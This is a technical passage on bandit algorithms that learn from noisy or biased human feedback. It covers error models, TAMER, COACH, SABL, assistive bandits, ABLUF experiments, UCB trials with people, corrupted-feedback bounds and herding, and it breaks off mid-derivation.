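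If these disagreements came only from independent mistakes, and each person made one with probability ε, two people would disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Disagreement of 23% to 37% would then mean that each person chose the wrong answer 13% to 25% of the time. But some disagreement reflects taste. One person may want a brief answer and another a thorough one, and neither is wrong, however many labels are collected. We can't tell mistakes from differences in taste using the disagreement rate alone. People who copy each other's ratings (herding) can also agree on a mistake, so low disagreement doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate.

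### Random flips

To correct for errors like these, a learner needs a model of the trainer, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible report. In the simplest one, the trainer reports the opposite of the truth with a fixed probability ε, like the earlier user who hit the wrong button 10% of the time. If a style truly satisfies the user with probability μ, the rate of "good" presses is

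(1 − ε)μ + ε(1 − μ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)μ

Every gap is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so an ε of 0.25, near the top of the range above, halves the gaps. At ε = 0.5 the presses contain no information, and above 0.5 the worst style looks best.

The model assumes that a user is equally likely to misjudge any draft, however hard it is to judge. But a user who would never approve a disastrous draft may easily misjudge a borderline one. A single error rate ε also can't describe a user who makes mistakes about only one style, such as the earlier user who was won over by compliments.

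### Boltzmann and Bradley–Terry models

For comparisons, researchers usually make errors more likely when the options are close in value. In the Boltzmann model, a trainer prefers option i to option j with probability

P(i over j) = e^(βU(i)) / (e^(βU(i)) + e^(βU(j))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(i) − U(j))))

where U is each option's true value and β, which can't be negative, is the trainer's *rationality*. At β = 0 the trainer chooses at random, and a very large β makes mistakes vanishingly rare.

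If two drafts are worth 7 and 5 out of ten, a trainer with β = 0.5 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a trainer with β = 2 picks it 98% of the time. If the drafts are worth 7 and 6.8, the figures fall to 52% and 60%, so even the more reliable trainer is often wrong about a close pair.

The Bradley–Terry model is the same formula without a separate β. A learner can't infer β from comparisons alone, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every value. Someone who chooses the better draft 73% of the time could be a careless person who sees a large difference or a careful person who sees a small one. Freedman and colleagues call the Boltzmann model the dominant one in safety training for language models. It is popular partly because it captures people's tendency to make more mistakes when a comparison is hard.

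The model doesn't account for bias. Whenever β is above 0, it assumes people choose the better option more than half the time, so enough comparisons will reveal it. This doesn't describe people who consistently prefer a flattering answer to a more useful one.

Most systems also use one β for everyone. Suppose half the labellers choose at random and the other half have β = 2. On the drafts worth 7 and 5, the group picks the better one 74% of the time, and a single β of about 0.53 gives the same rate. On drafts worth 9 and 3, that single β predicts 96%, but the group picks the better one only 75% of the time, because half its members still choose at random.

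### TAMER: feedback as a reward to predict

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, treats a trainer's feedback as a quantity to predict. It first assigns each piece of feedback to the actions the trainer probably meant. This matters when actions come quickly, because people take a moment to react. It then fits a model, R̂(s, a), of the feedback that action a will get in situation s. Finally, it takes the action with the highest prediction:

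a = argmax R̂(s, a)

TAMER gives no weight to later rewards, so it doesn't learn to repeat a loop of actions just to collect praise. It also has no confidence bonus, so in a bandit problem with unrelated arms it is essentially the greedy strategy.

TAMER's rule also assumes that feedback on an action doesn't depend on what else the learner has been doing. For example, a user might give style A a 9 at first, then a 5 once good short drafts have become normal. The predicted score for style A then falls, even though the drafts are just as good. The learner may switch to a worse style that the user last scored when they were easier to please. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot using TAMER that unlearned a behaviour because its trainer had stopped praising it.

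### COACH: feedback relative to current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested TAMER's assumption directly. Mechanical Turk workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a target quickly without crossing a forbidden area. In the first two rounds, one group saw the dog cross the area, a second saw it take a safe detour, and a third saw it take the best route. In the last round, every group saw the dog start on the safe detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers who had seen the dog cross the forbidden area gave this step an average of 9.8, those who had seen the detour gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the best route gave it −10.8.

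This resembles a contrast effect, but the researchers interpret it as sensible teaching: the workers rewarded improvement. They model the feedback as the *advantage* of an action, which measures how much better the action is than what the learner usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and then behaving as usual, and V is the expected total from behaving as usual throughout. In the writing example, the advantage of a style is its success rate minus the average success rate of the assistant's current drafts. If the assistant always writes in chatty style C, a formal draft in style B has an advantage of 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, so it gets mild praise. If the assistant always writes in style A, the same draft has an advantage of −0.20 and gets criticism. Style A's advantage shrinks from 0.30 to zero as the assistant adopts it,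 which is consistent with Cobot's keenest trainers ceasing to give feedback.

The algorithm based on this model is COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, by an amount that depends on the size of the feedback. When praise for a behaviour fades to zero, COACH doesn't unlearn the behaviour.

UCB averages old and new scores together, so it can rank styles wrongly when given this kind of feedback. Suppose the assistant mostly uses style C at first and writes ten drafts in style B, which average 0.10. It then finds style A and uses it almost all the time, and A's average sinks towards zero. Style B now wrongly ranks above A. Ignoring the bonuses, it takes about five more drafts in style B, at −0.20 each, to bring its average down to zero. The mistake corrects itself, but this takes longer the more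 often the assistant used style B early on.

COACH depends on the trainer having an accurate idea of the learner's current behaviour, which people can only estimate by watching. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can also behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback, the kind it was designed for. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

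### Silence as a message

Trainers who say nothing may be satisfied, dissatisfied or not paying attention. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues sorted 227 participants by what they usually did after correct and incorrect actions.

| Strategy | After a correct action | After an incorrect action | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
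| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 |

For more than half of these people, silence usually meant "wrong". To use this information, Loftin and colleagues assume that the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability s₊ after judging it correct and s₋ after judging it incorrect. So

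P(silence, if the action was correct) = (1 − ε)s₊ + εs₋

P(silence, if the action was incorrect) = εs₊ + (1 − ε)s₋

For a reward-focused trainer with ε = 0.1, s₊ = 0.1 and s₋ = 0.9, the probability of silence is 0.18 after a correct action and 0.82 after an incorrect one. Silence is therefore useful evidence that the action was incorrect, since it is about 4.6 times as likely in that case. When s₊ and s₋ are equal, silence gives no information about whether the action was correct. When both are zero, the trainer is never silent, and the model reduces to random flips of the feedback.

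The researchers built two algorithms on this model, SABL and I-SABL, to estimate which action the trainer considers correct in each situation. SABL uses fixed values of s₊ and s₋, while I-SABL infers the trainer's strategy from the feedback so far. Volunteers used them to train an animated dog to chase rats that could appear in twelve places. In the first study, SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that treated feedback as a number to maximize.

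SABL's advantage in that study probably came from treating each press as evidence about which action was right. It can't have come from interpreting silence, because the researchers had set s₊ and s₋ to the same value. The second study recruited only from dog-training forums, whose members used reward-focused training more often. There, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%, so inferring the meaning of silence helped. Only 26 people finished training at least one dog, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

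The model treats every action as either right or wrong, whereas in some other models approval falls off in a bell-shaped curve around the trainer's ideal. It also assumes that each trainer keeps the same strategy, but Cobot's trainers changed theirs. Silence is informative only if people respond fairly often. Meta's chatbot users hardly ever left a heart, so silence was almost as likely after a good message as after a bad one.

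### Trainers who are still learning what they like

All these models assume that the trainer already knows what is good. But a user in a new job may not know whether colleagues answer short emails or formal ones, and may ask for different styles to find out. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study this situation in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In each round, the person asks the assistant for an arm, and the assistant pulls either that arm or another one. The person then sees which arm was pulled and its reward. The assistant never sees the reward, so it has to work out which arm is best from the person's requests.

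The robot can easily help a person who already knows the best arm and asks for it more often than any other. If it always pulls the arm with the most requests so far, its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs, whereas an ordinary bandit learner's regret keeps growing. If the user asks for style A 80% of the time and for B and C 10% each, Chan and colleagues' formula gives a limit of about 1.5 lost satisfying replies.

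The same rule can fail badly with a person who is still learning. If the user follows the greedy strategy, for example, the user and the robot may both abandon style A after one failed draft. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can get stuck on a worse arm, so that regret grows linearly. The robot can avoid this by trying every arm occasionally, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise following the most frequent request. The average loss per round then goes to zero if the person asks most often for the arm with the best results so far.

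To measure how much a wrong model of the person reduces reward, Chan and colleagues simulated people who each followed one of five learning policies and played 50 rounds with four arms. They trained a separate robot to help each kind of person, and another to help someone who already knew the best arm and made only random slips. The table shows the change in total reward compared with the person playing alone.

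| Simulated person | How the person chooses | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumes the person knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | Best average so far, but a random arm 10% of the time | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Same arm after a success, random other arm after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | Highest random draw from current beliefs | +0.60 | −0.19 |
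| Upper credible limit | A UCB-type rule with added randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | A near-optimal balance of exploring and exploiting | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the correct model, the robot helped everyone except the person using the Gittins index, who had little room to improve and did slightly worse. Chan and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training of the robot. When the robot assumed that the person already knew the best arm, it treated early experiments as settled preferences, and its help made four of the five people worse off. After five choices, this assumption had made the robot's estimates for three of the five policies less accurate than if it had ignored the choices.

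The robot helped most when the person played win-stay-lose-shift, a policy that learns badly alone. It never settles on an arm, so its regret grows linearly. But the person's requests reveal every reward, because they ask for the same arm again if the last pull succeeded and a different one if it failed. The robot can therefore run a good bandit algorithm as if it saw the rewards itself. With the robot's help, this person's regret over 50 rounds was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best policy playing alone. Across twelve variants of the policies, regret with help tended to be lower when the first five requests revealed more about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82).

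These simulations involved no real people, and nobody knows which policy, if any, a given user follows. A wrong guess about how the person learns can also do harm. For instance, the epsilon-greedy person benefited only from the robot built for that policy. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) paired real people with bandit algorithms and found that an algorithm's performance alone did not reliably predict how well the team would do. People did much better with an algorithm slightly better than themselves, but could do much worse with one that was only as good as they were.

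People may also learn from a distorted view of their own rewards. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates a person who explores like UCB but gives losses too much weight. A robot programmed with the exact form of this bias tried to undo it. When the riskier arm was better, the person's total reward was 81.98 alone and 84.12 with the robot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Unbiased UCB earned 100.44. When the safer arm was better, the person's caution helped, and the robot's correction lowered the total from 161.41 to 159.18.

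## What happened when UCB was trained by people pressing "good" and "bad"?

He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, ran UCB directly on people's feedback, counting "good" as +1, "bad" as −1 and no feedback as 0. UCB lost to their own method in both of their experiments with people, and in one it came last of four. The main reason was probably too little feedback rather than misleading feedback. UCB needs many presses, and each person gave only about 15 per situation.

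### A bell curve of approval

In Loftin and colleagues' model of silence, every action is either right or wrong. He and colleagues wanted to allow for near misses, such as a light slightly dimmer than the user's favourite, which may still get a "good". In their model, the probability of "good" falls off as a bell curve with the distance d from the trainer's preferred action. The probability of "bad" rises with distance, and silence takes up the rest:

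P(good) = μ₊ e^(−d²/2σ²)

P(bad) = μ₋ [1 − (1 − ε) e^(−d²/2σ²)]

P(silence) = 1 − P(good) − P(bad)

Here μ₊ is the probability of praise for the favourite, and μ₋ is the highest probability of criticism, approached far from the favourite. The width σ determines how quickly approval fades with distance. The constant ε, which the researchers set to 0.01, leaves a small chance that even the favourite gets a "bad".

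This example uses a lamp with ten brightness levels and a user with μ₊ = 0.8, μ₋ = 0.6 and σ = 2. The last column gives the average score that UCB would receive.

| Distance from favourite | Good | Bad | Silence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 levels | 80% | 1% | 19% | 0.79 |
| 1 level | 71% | 8% | 22% | 0.63 |
| 2 levels | 49% | 24% | 28% | 0.25 |
| 4 levels | 11% | 52% | 37% | −0.41 |

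(Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.) This user praises more readily than they criticize, so silence becomes more common further from the favourite. For a user who criticizes more readily than they praise, silence would become less common further from the favourite.

The model only makes sense for arms with a natural order. Brightness levels have one, but the writing assistant's three styles don't.

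### How ABLUF works

He and colleagues' method is called ABLUF (Adaptive Bayesian Learning with Uncertain Feedback). It has to estimate both the favourite and the width of the curve, and each estimate depends on the other. If the curve is narrow, a "good" at level 5 means that the favourite is level 5 or very close to it. If the curve is wide, the favourite could be several levels away. ABLUF therefore alternates between the two:

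1. It takes the action that it currently believes to be the favourite, starting with a random one, and records the feedback.
2. It keeps the width fixed and re-estimates the favourite. It doesn't know μ₊ and μ₋, so it considers all possible values and gives more weight to those that better explain the feedback so far, including feedback from other situations. For each possible favourite, it calculates the logarithm of the probability of the feedback in this situation, averaged over those values. It picks the action with the highest result. A new favourite changes the weights, so ABLUF repeats the calculation until its choice stays the same.
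3. It keeps the favourite fixed and adjusts the width. Suppose the trainer praises the favourite 90% of the time and another action 50% of the time. The ratio is 0.56, which fits a width of about 0.9 if the other action is one level away and 1.8 if it is two levels away. ABLUF moves σ a small step towards the value that best fits such ratios. It does the same for criticism, using the most disliked action as the reference. Then it returns to the first step.

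Statisticians call the method in step 2 expectation–maximization. Step 3 uses ratios because μ₊ and μ₋ cancel out of them.

ABLUF has no confidence bonus and always picks the level it currently estimates to be best. It moves away from a bad level because criticism counts against that level and its neighbours. If a level gets only praise, ABLUF stays there, even if the next level would be slightly better.

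### Training a virtual dog

In the first experiment, 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats. A rat appeared at one of the four edges of the screen and moved to one of six points along that edge. The dog chose one of the same six points. The closer the dog was to the rat, the more likely it was to catch it. Each edge had its own best point, where the rat went most often.

The dog's choices were hard to judge because the rat moved at random. The rat went to the best point only about 40% of the time when that point was near the middle of the edge, according to the paper's formula. So a trainer could see the dog make the best choice and miss, or make a worse choice and succeed.

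Each person trained the dog with UCB, ABLUF and ISABL, in random order and without knowing which was which. ISABL, Loftin and colleagues' algorithm (I-SABL in their paper), infers what a trainer's silence means. Training at an edge ended when the trainer was satisfied or after 15 steps. ABLUF needed fewer steps than the other two, caught more rats per step and ended closer to the best choices. All three differences were statistically significant.

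### Choosing the light in a room

In the second experiment, 40 students sat in a room with a remotely controlled bulb. The algorithms had to learn each student's preferred brightness for reading, watching videos and talking, choosing from ten levels between 0% and 99%. Students had to press "good", "bad" or "no feedback". In a fourth condition, they chose the brightness directly.

The researchers set no limit on the number of steps. When a student thought an algorithm had learned their preference, they stayed in that light for a minute and then gave feedback for two more steps. The algorithm passed if it kept the same light level throughout and the student still liked that level. The researchers did not count repeated choices at the end.

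They also measured discomfort as the sum of the squared distances between each level shown and the favourite. The table gives the average and standard deviation for each situation.

| Method | Steps | Accumulated distance |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 14.72 ± 3.49 | 40.48 ± 11.09 |
| ISABL | 8.21 ± 3.37 | 23.22 ± 11.82 |
| Direct choice | 7.85 ± 2.32 | 17.75 ± 4.68 |
| ABLUF | 5.96 ± 1.50 | 13.33 ± 4.59 |

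ABLUF did significantly better than the others on both measures, but the second measure adds little to the first. Dividing distance by steps gives about 2.8 for both UCB and ISABL and about 2.2 for the other two. On average, UCB's light was no further from the favourite at each step than ISABL's, but students had to put up with it for longer.

Surprisingly, ABLUF beat direct choice. People choosing directly had to compare similar levels to find their favourite, according to He and colleagues, and often overcorrected by replacing a very bright light with a very dark one. They may also have done worse because they were pickier. The researchers treated the level at which a student stopped as that student's favourite, so they couldn't tell whether an algorithm had found the best level or just one that was good enough.

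For a user like the one in the example, six presses are too few to tell the favourite level from its neighbour. Their average scores differ by only 0.16, so it would take about 80 presses on each to be reasonably sure which was better. ABLUF's quick success therefore suggests either that the students had much narrower curves or that many of them settled for a level near the best.

### Simulated trainers who break the model

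The researchers also ran simulations to test how much ABLUF depends on its model. When simulated trainers followed the bell curve, ABLUF beat UCB and ISABL. A version given the correct width from the start did better, and versions with a wrong fixed width did worse. With nine actions and only 15 steps per situation, ABLUF had too little feedback to estimate the width well.

Other simulated trainers did not follow the model. Their probabilities of praise, criticism and silence were random for each action, except that the best action was the most likely to be praised and the least likely to be criticized. With four situations and six actions, ABLUF again did better than both other algorithms.

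He and colleagues call this the worst case, but it still guarantees that the best action gets the best feedback. A trainer swayed by compliments, like the earlier user who pressed "good" too often for the chatty style, would break that guarantee. The simulations therefore show that ABLUF can cope with feedback that doesn't follow a bell curve, but they don't show that it can cope with bias.

### Why UCB lost

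The feedback in He and colleagues' model ranks the arms correctly. With their coding, an arm's average score is

(μ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋) e^(−d²/2σ²) − μ₋

which falls as the distance from the favourite grows. The favourite therefore has the highest average whether the trainer mostly praises or mostly criticizes, and counting silence as 0 doesn't change the order. With a large enough bonus, UCB would find the favourite in time.

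But UCB1 has to try every arm once before it can use its bonus to choose. With ten brightness levels, that takes ten steps, while ABLUF needed only six in total. Changing the size of the bonus could not have made UCB1 as fast as ABLUF.

The test at the end also put UCB1 at a disadvantage. Suppose the favourite and the level next to it both get a "good" on the first try. UCB1 then alternates between them for as long as both get praise, because each try lowers the bonus of the level it just used, so it can't pass a test that requires it to stay on one level. This exploration would be useful in a long run, but not to a student who already likes the light.

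UCB1 also learns nothing about one level from feedback on its neighbours. If someone presses "bad" for the darkest level, UCB1 still has to try the second darkest, while ABLUF can infer that the second darkest is probably too dark as well.

UCB's failure to use the similarity between neighbouring levels may explain less of the result than it seems to. ISABL treats all wrong levels alike, so it doesn't use that similarity either, yet it needed 6.5 fewer steps than UCB. ABLUF needed only 2.3 fewer than ISABL. ABLUF also won with simulated trainers whose probabilities were random, even though an action's neighbours then carried no information about it. Much of ABLUF's advantage over UCB probably came from not having to try every action, but the algorithms differ in several ways, so the experiments can't separate the causes exactly.

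The bonus that He and colleagues print is also too small for UCB1's regret proof. Feedback scores run from −1 to +1, a range of 2, so the proof requires a bonus twice as large.

In such a short experiment, however, the smaller bonus may have helped UCB. When the scores are rescaled to between 0 and 1, this bonus equals the half-sized one that Garivier and Cappé used in their simulations. Doubling it would have made UCB explore even more.

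### A mistake in the printed formula

The paper also swaps two numbers in UCB's bonus. For action a in situation s, it prints

√(2 log t(s,a) / t(s))

where t(s,a) is the number of times the algorithm has chosen the action and t(s) is the number of times the situation has occurred. The correct bonus is √(2 log t(s) / t(s,a)).

The printed formula would reverse UCB's behaviour. An action with one try would get no bonus, because log 1 is 0, and an untried action would have no defined bonus. After 14 steps, a level with five tries would get a bonus of 0.48 instead of 1.03, and a level with one try would get 0 instead of 2.30. An algorithm that followed the printed formula would favour familiar levels and, like the greedy strategy, could get stuck on the first one that a student praised.

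The swapped formula may be a misprint. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning Methods* (He, 2021), gives the correct formula in its background chapter but repeats the swapped one in its account of these experiments. Neither text shows which formula the experiments used, though the researchers published their code.

The reported distances also leave this unclear. If UCB had tried all ten levels, the squared distances would have totalled at least 85, even for a student whose favourite was in the middle, but the reported average is 40.48. Either UCB often skipped some levels, which the correct formula would prevent, or the researchers added up plain distances instead of squared ones. In that case, ten first tries would total at least 25, and 40.48 would be plausible. The average of 14.72 steps also fits ten first tries followed by a few more. UCB's poor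 result is therefore weak evidence about UCB1 until someone checks the code or repeats the experiment.

### Later trials with people

Later studies have tested UCB on other kinds of human feedback. In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had online workers read 50 comics and rate each from 1 to 9. The arms were five comic series, and UCB chose the comics for 40 of the workers.

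| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explore, then commit | 6.49 |
| UCB | 6.47 |
| Readers choose for themselves | 6.39 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.25 |
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | 6.15 |

UCB came close to the top here, perhaps because it had ten rounds per arm, compared with about one and a half in the lighting experiment. Still, the differences between methods were small compared with the differences between readers, so the ranking is uncertain. The method with the highest average tried the five series during the first six comics and then stuck with the best one, so UCB's continued exploration brought no visible benefit. UCB's bonus was also only an eighth of the size that UCB1's proof requires for a scale from 1 to 9.

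In *Learning to Communicate Functional States with Nonverbal Expressions for Improved Human-Robot Collaboration*, Roy, Croft and Kulić (2024) used UCB1 to find sounds from which people could tell whether a robot was stuck, making progress or finished. The study used 27 sounds and 24 participants. After each sound, the participant guessed the robot's state and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The reward was the confidence rating, made negative if the guess was wrong.

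Participants recognized the robot's state significantly more often after the training, even with a second robot whose sounds the algorithm had not used. The study didn't compare UCB1 with another learning algorithm, so it doesn't show whether UCB1 was a good choice. Without earlier data, training took 39 to 41 steps on average, and several participants found it "long, tedious, and excessively repetitive". When the algorithm started with estimates based on sounds that earlier users had suggested, it needed 16 to 18 steps.

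The algorithm explored mainly because every sound started with the highest possible estimate, so it had to try them all. The bonus contributed little. Roy and colleagues halved it even though their rewards ranged from −10 to 10, which left it at a fortieth of the size the proof requires.

Participants ended up with more similar sounds when the algorithm started from earlier users' suggestions than when it started from nothing. The earlier data may have influenced what people learned to accept, and some may have settled for a suggested sound before hearing one that suited them better.

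### What a fairer comparison would include

He and colleagues compared a method designed for ordered brightness levels with a version of UCB that ignores the order. A fairer comparison would include a UCB that shares information between nearby levels. Linear UCB, which the thesis also describes, can do this if its features are the brightness level and its square. Three weights then describe the estimated approval as a curve with a single peak, however many levels there are.

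Suppose the favourite is level 6 and the student presses "bad" at level 2, "good" at level 5 and "bad" at level 9. The curve through these three scores peaks at 5.5, so the next try would probably be close to the favourite. UCB1 would still have seven levels to try. One press per level is little evidence, so the bonus would still be needed. The curve is also only an approximation, because it keeps falling away from the peak, whereas approval in the bell-curve model levels off.

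Such a comparison should also include a version of ABLUF that can't use the order of the levels. If that version still beat UCB1 easily, ABLUF's main advantage would be that it can stop exploring. A UCB that starts with earlier users' data, as in Roy and colleagues' study, would show how much of the delay comes from knowing nothing at the start.

ISABL could also have a stronger replacement. *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (2019) uses a feedback model related to ISABL's, in which the probability of praise depends on how much better an action is than the alternatives. That model can distinguish a slightly wrong action from a very wrong one without assuming a bell curve.

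The experiment would also need a separate measure of each student's favourite, such as blind comparisons of neighbouring levels on another day. Sessions of different lengths would show whether UCB catches up after 50 or 100 presses instead of 15.

Better buttons might reduce the number of presses more than a better algorithm would. *An intelligent lighting system* describes a lamp that learns from "too bright" and "too dark", and treats a user who leaves the light alone as satisfied. If the replies were always accurate, a lamp with ten levels could find the user's favourite in at most four tries by starting near the middle and halving the remaining range each time. Real users sometimes give different replies to the same light, so the system treats each reply as probabilistic.

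## Which errors in feedback can UCB correct, and which can no algorithm correct?

UCB can cope with random slips unchanged. Suppose the user presses the wrong button 20% of the time, regardless of the draft. By the random-flip formula, a style with a true success rate of μ then gets "good" at a rate of 0.2 + 0.6μ.

| Style | Satisfies the user | Gets "good" | Gap in true reward | Gap in presses |
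|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 62% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| C | 40% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.18 |

The arms stay in the same order, but every gap shrinks to 0.6 times its true size. The number of pulls UCB1 needs to rule out a worse arm grows with 1/gap², so it needs 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times as many pulls.

The increase is a little smaller in a run of 10,000 rounds, because style A's bonus is still large enough to affect the choice. If every average equals its mean, UCB1 uses style B about 670 times instead of 310, and style C about 360 times instead of 155. The regret rises from about 109 satisfying replies to about 244.

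A better algorithm can't avoid these extra pulls. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) extends the Lai–Robbins limit to distorted feedback. For style B at 10,000 rounds, the slips raise the limit from about 106 pulls to about 310. The limit applies even if the algorithm is given the exact error rate, because the rate doesn't show which presses were slips.

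Gajane and colleagues studied flips that people add on purpose to protect users' privacy. If a user's device reverses 20% of presses before sending them, the company can never be sure what the user thought of a particular draft. The company can still find the best style, but it needs more pulls than it would without the flips.

The two kinds of error don't have to be equally common. If a user presses "good" for a share a of the drafts that satisfy them and a share b of those that don't, an option that satisfies them at rate μ gets "good" at rate b + (a − b)μ. The gap between any two options is multiplied by a − b, so their order stays the same whenever a is larger than b.

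Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find the same threshold in a bandit model of language-model training, where an imperfect checker marks answers as right or wrong. They also trained a small model to write Python code and added artificial errors to the rewards. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when a − b was positive and fell when it was negative. In their theory, errors with a positive a − b slow the training but don't change where it ends up. This result assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. A checker that accepts one kind of wrong answer more often than others is more like the user who falls for compliments.

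### When average feedback puts the arms in the wrong order

UCB finds the best arm if that arm has the highest average feedback. This holds whenever average feedback rises with average true reward, but feedback doesn't have to rank every arm correctly, since swapping two worse arms does little harm. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) makes a related assumption for learning from a fixed set of ratings, restricting the raters' average bias so that the ratings still identify the best choice.

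The condition can fail even when the user never scores a worse draft above a better one. Suppose one style always produces drafts worth 5 out of 10, while another produces drafts worth 10 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 6. If the user scores the 10s and 0s correctly but gives a 7 to every draft worth 5, the first style averages 7 and the second still averages 6. UCB then settles on the first style, which is worse, because it compares average scores and the user's error raises only the first style's average.

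If the learner knows how the feedback is distorted, it can often undo the damage. Gajane and colleagues describe each arm's distortion with a function g, which converts the arm's average true reward into its average feedback. Their algorithm UCB-CF calculates an upper confidence bound on the feedback and then applies g in reverse. In the earlier example, the user pressed "good" after 60% of the chatty drafts that failed, so for style C

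g(μ) = 0.6 + 0.4μ

An observed rate of 0.76 converts back to a true rate of 0.40, which correctly puts style C last. Dividing by 0.4 also makes style C's bonus 2.5 times as large, so ruling it out takes about six times as many pulls as it would with accurate presses.

UCB-CF can use feedback that is always reversed. A user who always presses the wrong button gives as much information as a user who is always right, provided the learner knows the feedback is reversed. The method fails if g rises and then falls, because two different true rates can then produce the same feedback.

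When nobody knows the distortion, there may be no algorithm that can find the best style from presses alone. Suppose style C gets "good" 76% of the time and style A, whose presses are accurate, gets it 70% of the time. In one world, style C satisfies the user 40% of the time and compliments account for the rest. In another, there are no compliments and style C satisfies the user 76% of the time. The presses look the same in both worlds, so any algorithm chooses styles the same way in both. If it always uses style A, it loses 0.06 satisfying replies per round in the second world. If it always uses style C, it loses 0.3 per round in the first. Using style C one time in six makes the larger of the two losses as small as possible. The loss is then 0.05 per round in either world, or 50,000 replies in a million rounds. To do better, the designer needs evidence other than presses, such as a record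 of which emails got the desired answer.

### Following the crowd

So far, each style of draft has had a fixed rate of "good" ratings. The rate is no longer fixed if users can see how others rated that style. Suppose the assistant serves many people and shows, beside each draft, the share of earlier users who pressed "good" for its style. Some users will then herd, leaning towards the majority.

There is good experimental evidence that earlier ratings influence later ones. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik et al., 2013) reports a randomized experiment that manipulated the ratings of comments on a social news site, covering 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. An artificial positive rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average. Artificial negative ratings had no such lasting effect because other users corrected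 them.

Herding doesn't happen everywhere, though. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* tested whether reviewers at the machine-learning conference ICML 2020 followed whoever opened the discussion of a paper. Changing who spoke first made no statistically significant difference to acceptance rates.

Tang and Ho (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback*, ask whether a bandit algorithm can find the best arm when users herd, meaning that past ratings influence their feedback. In each round, a new user has a good or bad experience with the chosen arm and gives positive or negative feedback. The learner sees only the feedback, although regret is calculated from the experiences. They find that the answer depends on whether past ratings gain influence as they accumulate.

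### When the past has a fixed influence

In Tang and Ho's *average-herding* model, the probability of positive feedback is F(μ, ρ), where μ is the arm's true success rate and ρ is the share of positive feedback it has received so far. F rises with μ and never falls as ρ rises. In the simplest version, users take a weighted average of the two. If they give a weight of 0.75 to past ratings,

F(μ, ρ) = 0.25μ + 0.75ρ

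A user who sees that 90% of earlier users liked a style with a true success rate of 0.7 presses "good" with probability 0.85.

To see where the running average ends up, look at how one report changes it. After n reports, a new report X, which is 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", changes the average to

new ρ = ρ − (ρ − X) / (n + 1)

The expected value of X is F(μ, ρ), so on average ρ moves by −(ρ − F(μ, ρ)) / (n + 1). This has the same form as gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a curve by repeatedly stepping downhill, with larger steps where the slope is steeper. Here the curve is any function G whose slope at ρ is ρ − F(μ, ρ). The steps shrink as reports accumulate, and the randomness of each press adds noise. The users aren't trying to minimize anything, but the comparison is useful because mathematicians know a lot about where such a process goes and how fast.

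With the weights above, the slope is 0.25(ρ − μ), so G is a bowl:

G = (ρ − μ)² / 8

Its lowest point is at ρ = μ, so the average eventually reaches the true success rate despite the herding. But the bowl is only a quarter as steep as it would be without herding, and the average moves towards the bottom very slowly.

Suppose the first user of style A presses "bad". Without herding, this press hardly affects the average, which is expected to be 0.69 after 100 reports. With herding, the expected average is 0.46 after 100 reports, which is below the true success rate of style B, and only 0.62 after 10,000. Herding makes errors shrink in proportion to 1/n^0.25 instead of 1/√n, so halving them takes 16 times as many reports instead of four times as many.

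UCB1's bonus isn't designed for such slow convergence. If style A has had 10,000 reports by round 20,000, its bonus is about 0.04, while the expected shortfall from that first press is still 0.08. The upper confidence bound is then probably below the true success rate, so the regret proof no longer works.

### How Avg-UCB allows for herding

Tang and Ho's algorithm, Avg-UCB, changes UCB in two ways. Before comparing arms, it converts each arm's running average into an estimate of its true success rate, by finding the μ̂ for which

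F(μ̂, ρ) = ρ

This is the success rate that would make the current average a resting point. In the weighted-average example, the solution is simply μ̂ = ρ, so the conversion changes nothing. It matters when users have other habits as well. Suppose users give half their weight to past ratings and half to their own experience, and report their own experience with the 20% error rate from the start of this section. Then

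F(μ, ρ) = 0.5(0.2 + 0.6μ) + 0.5ρ

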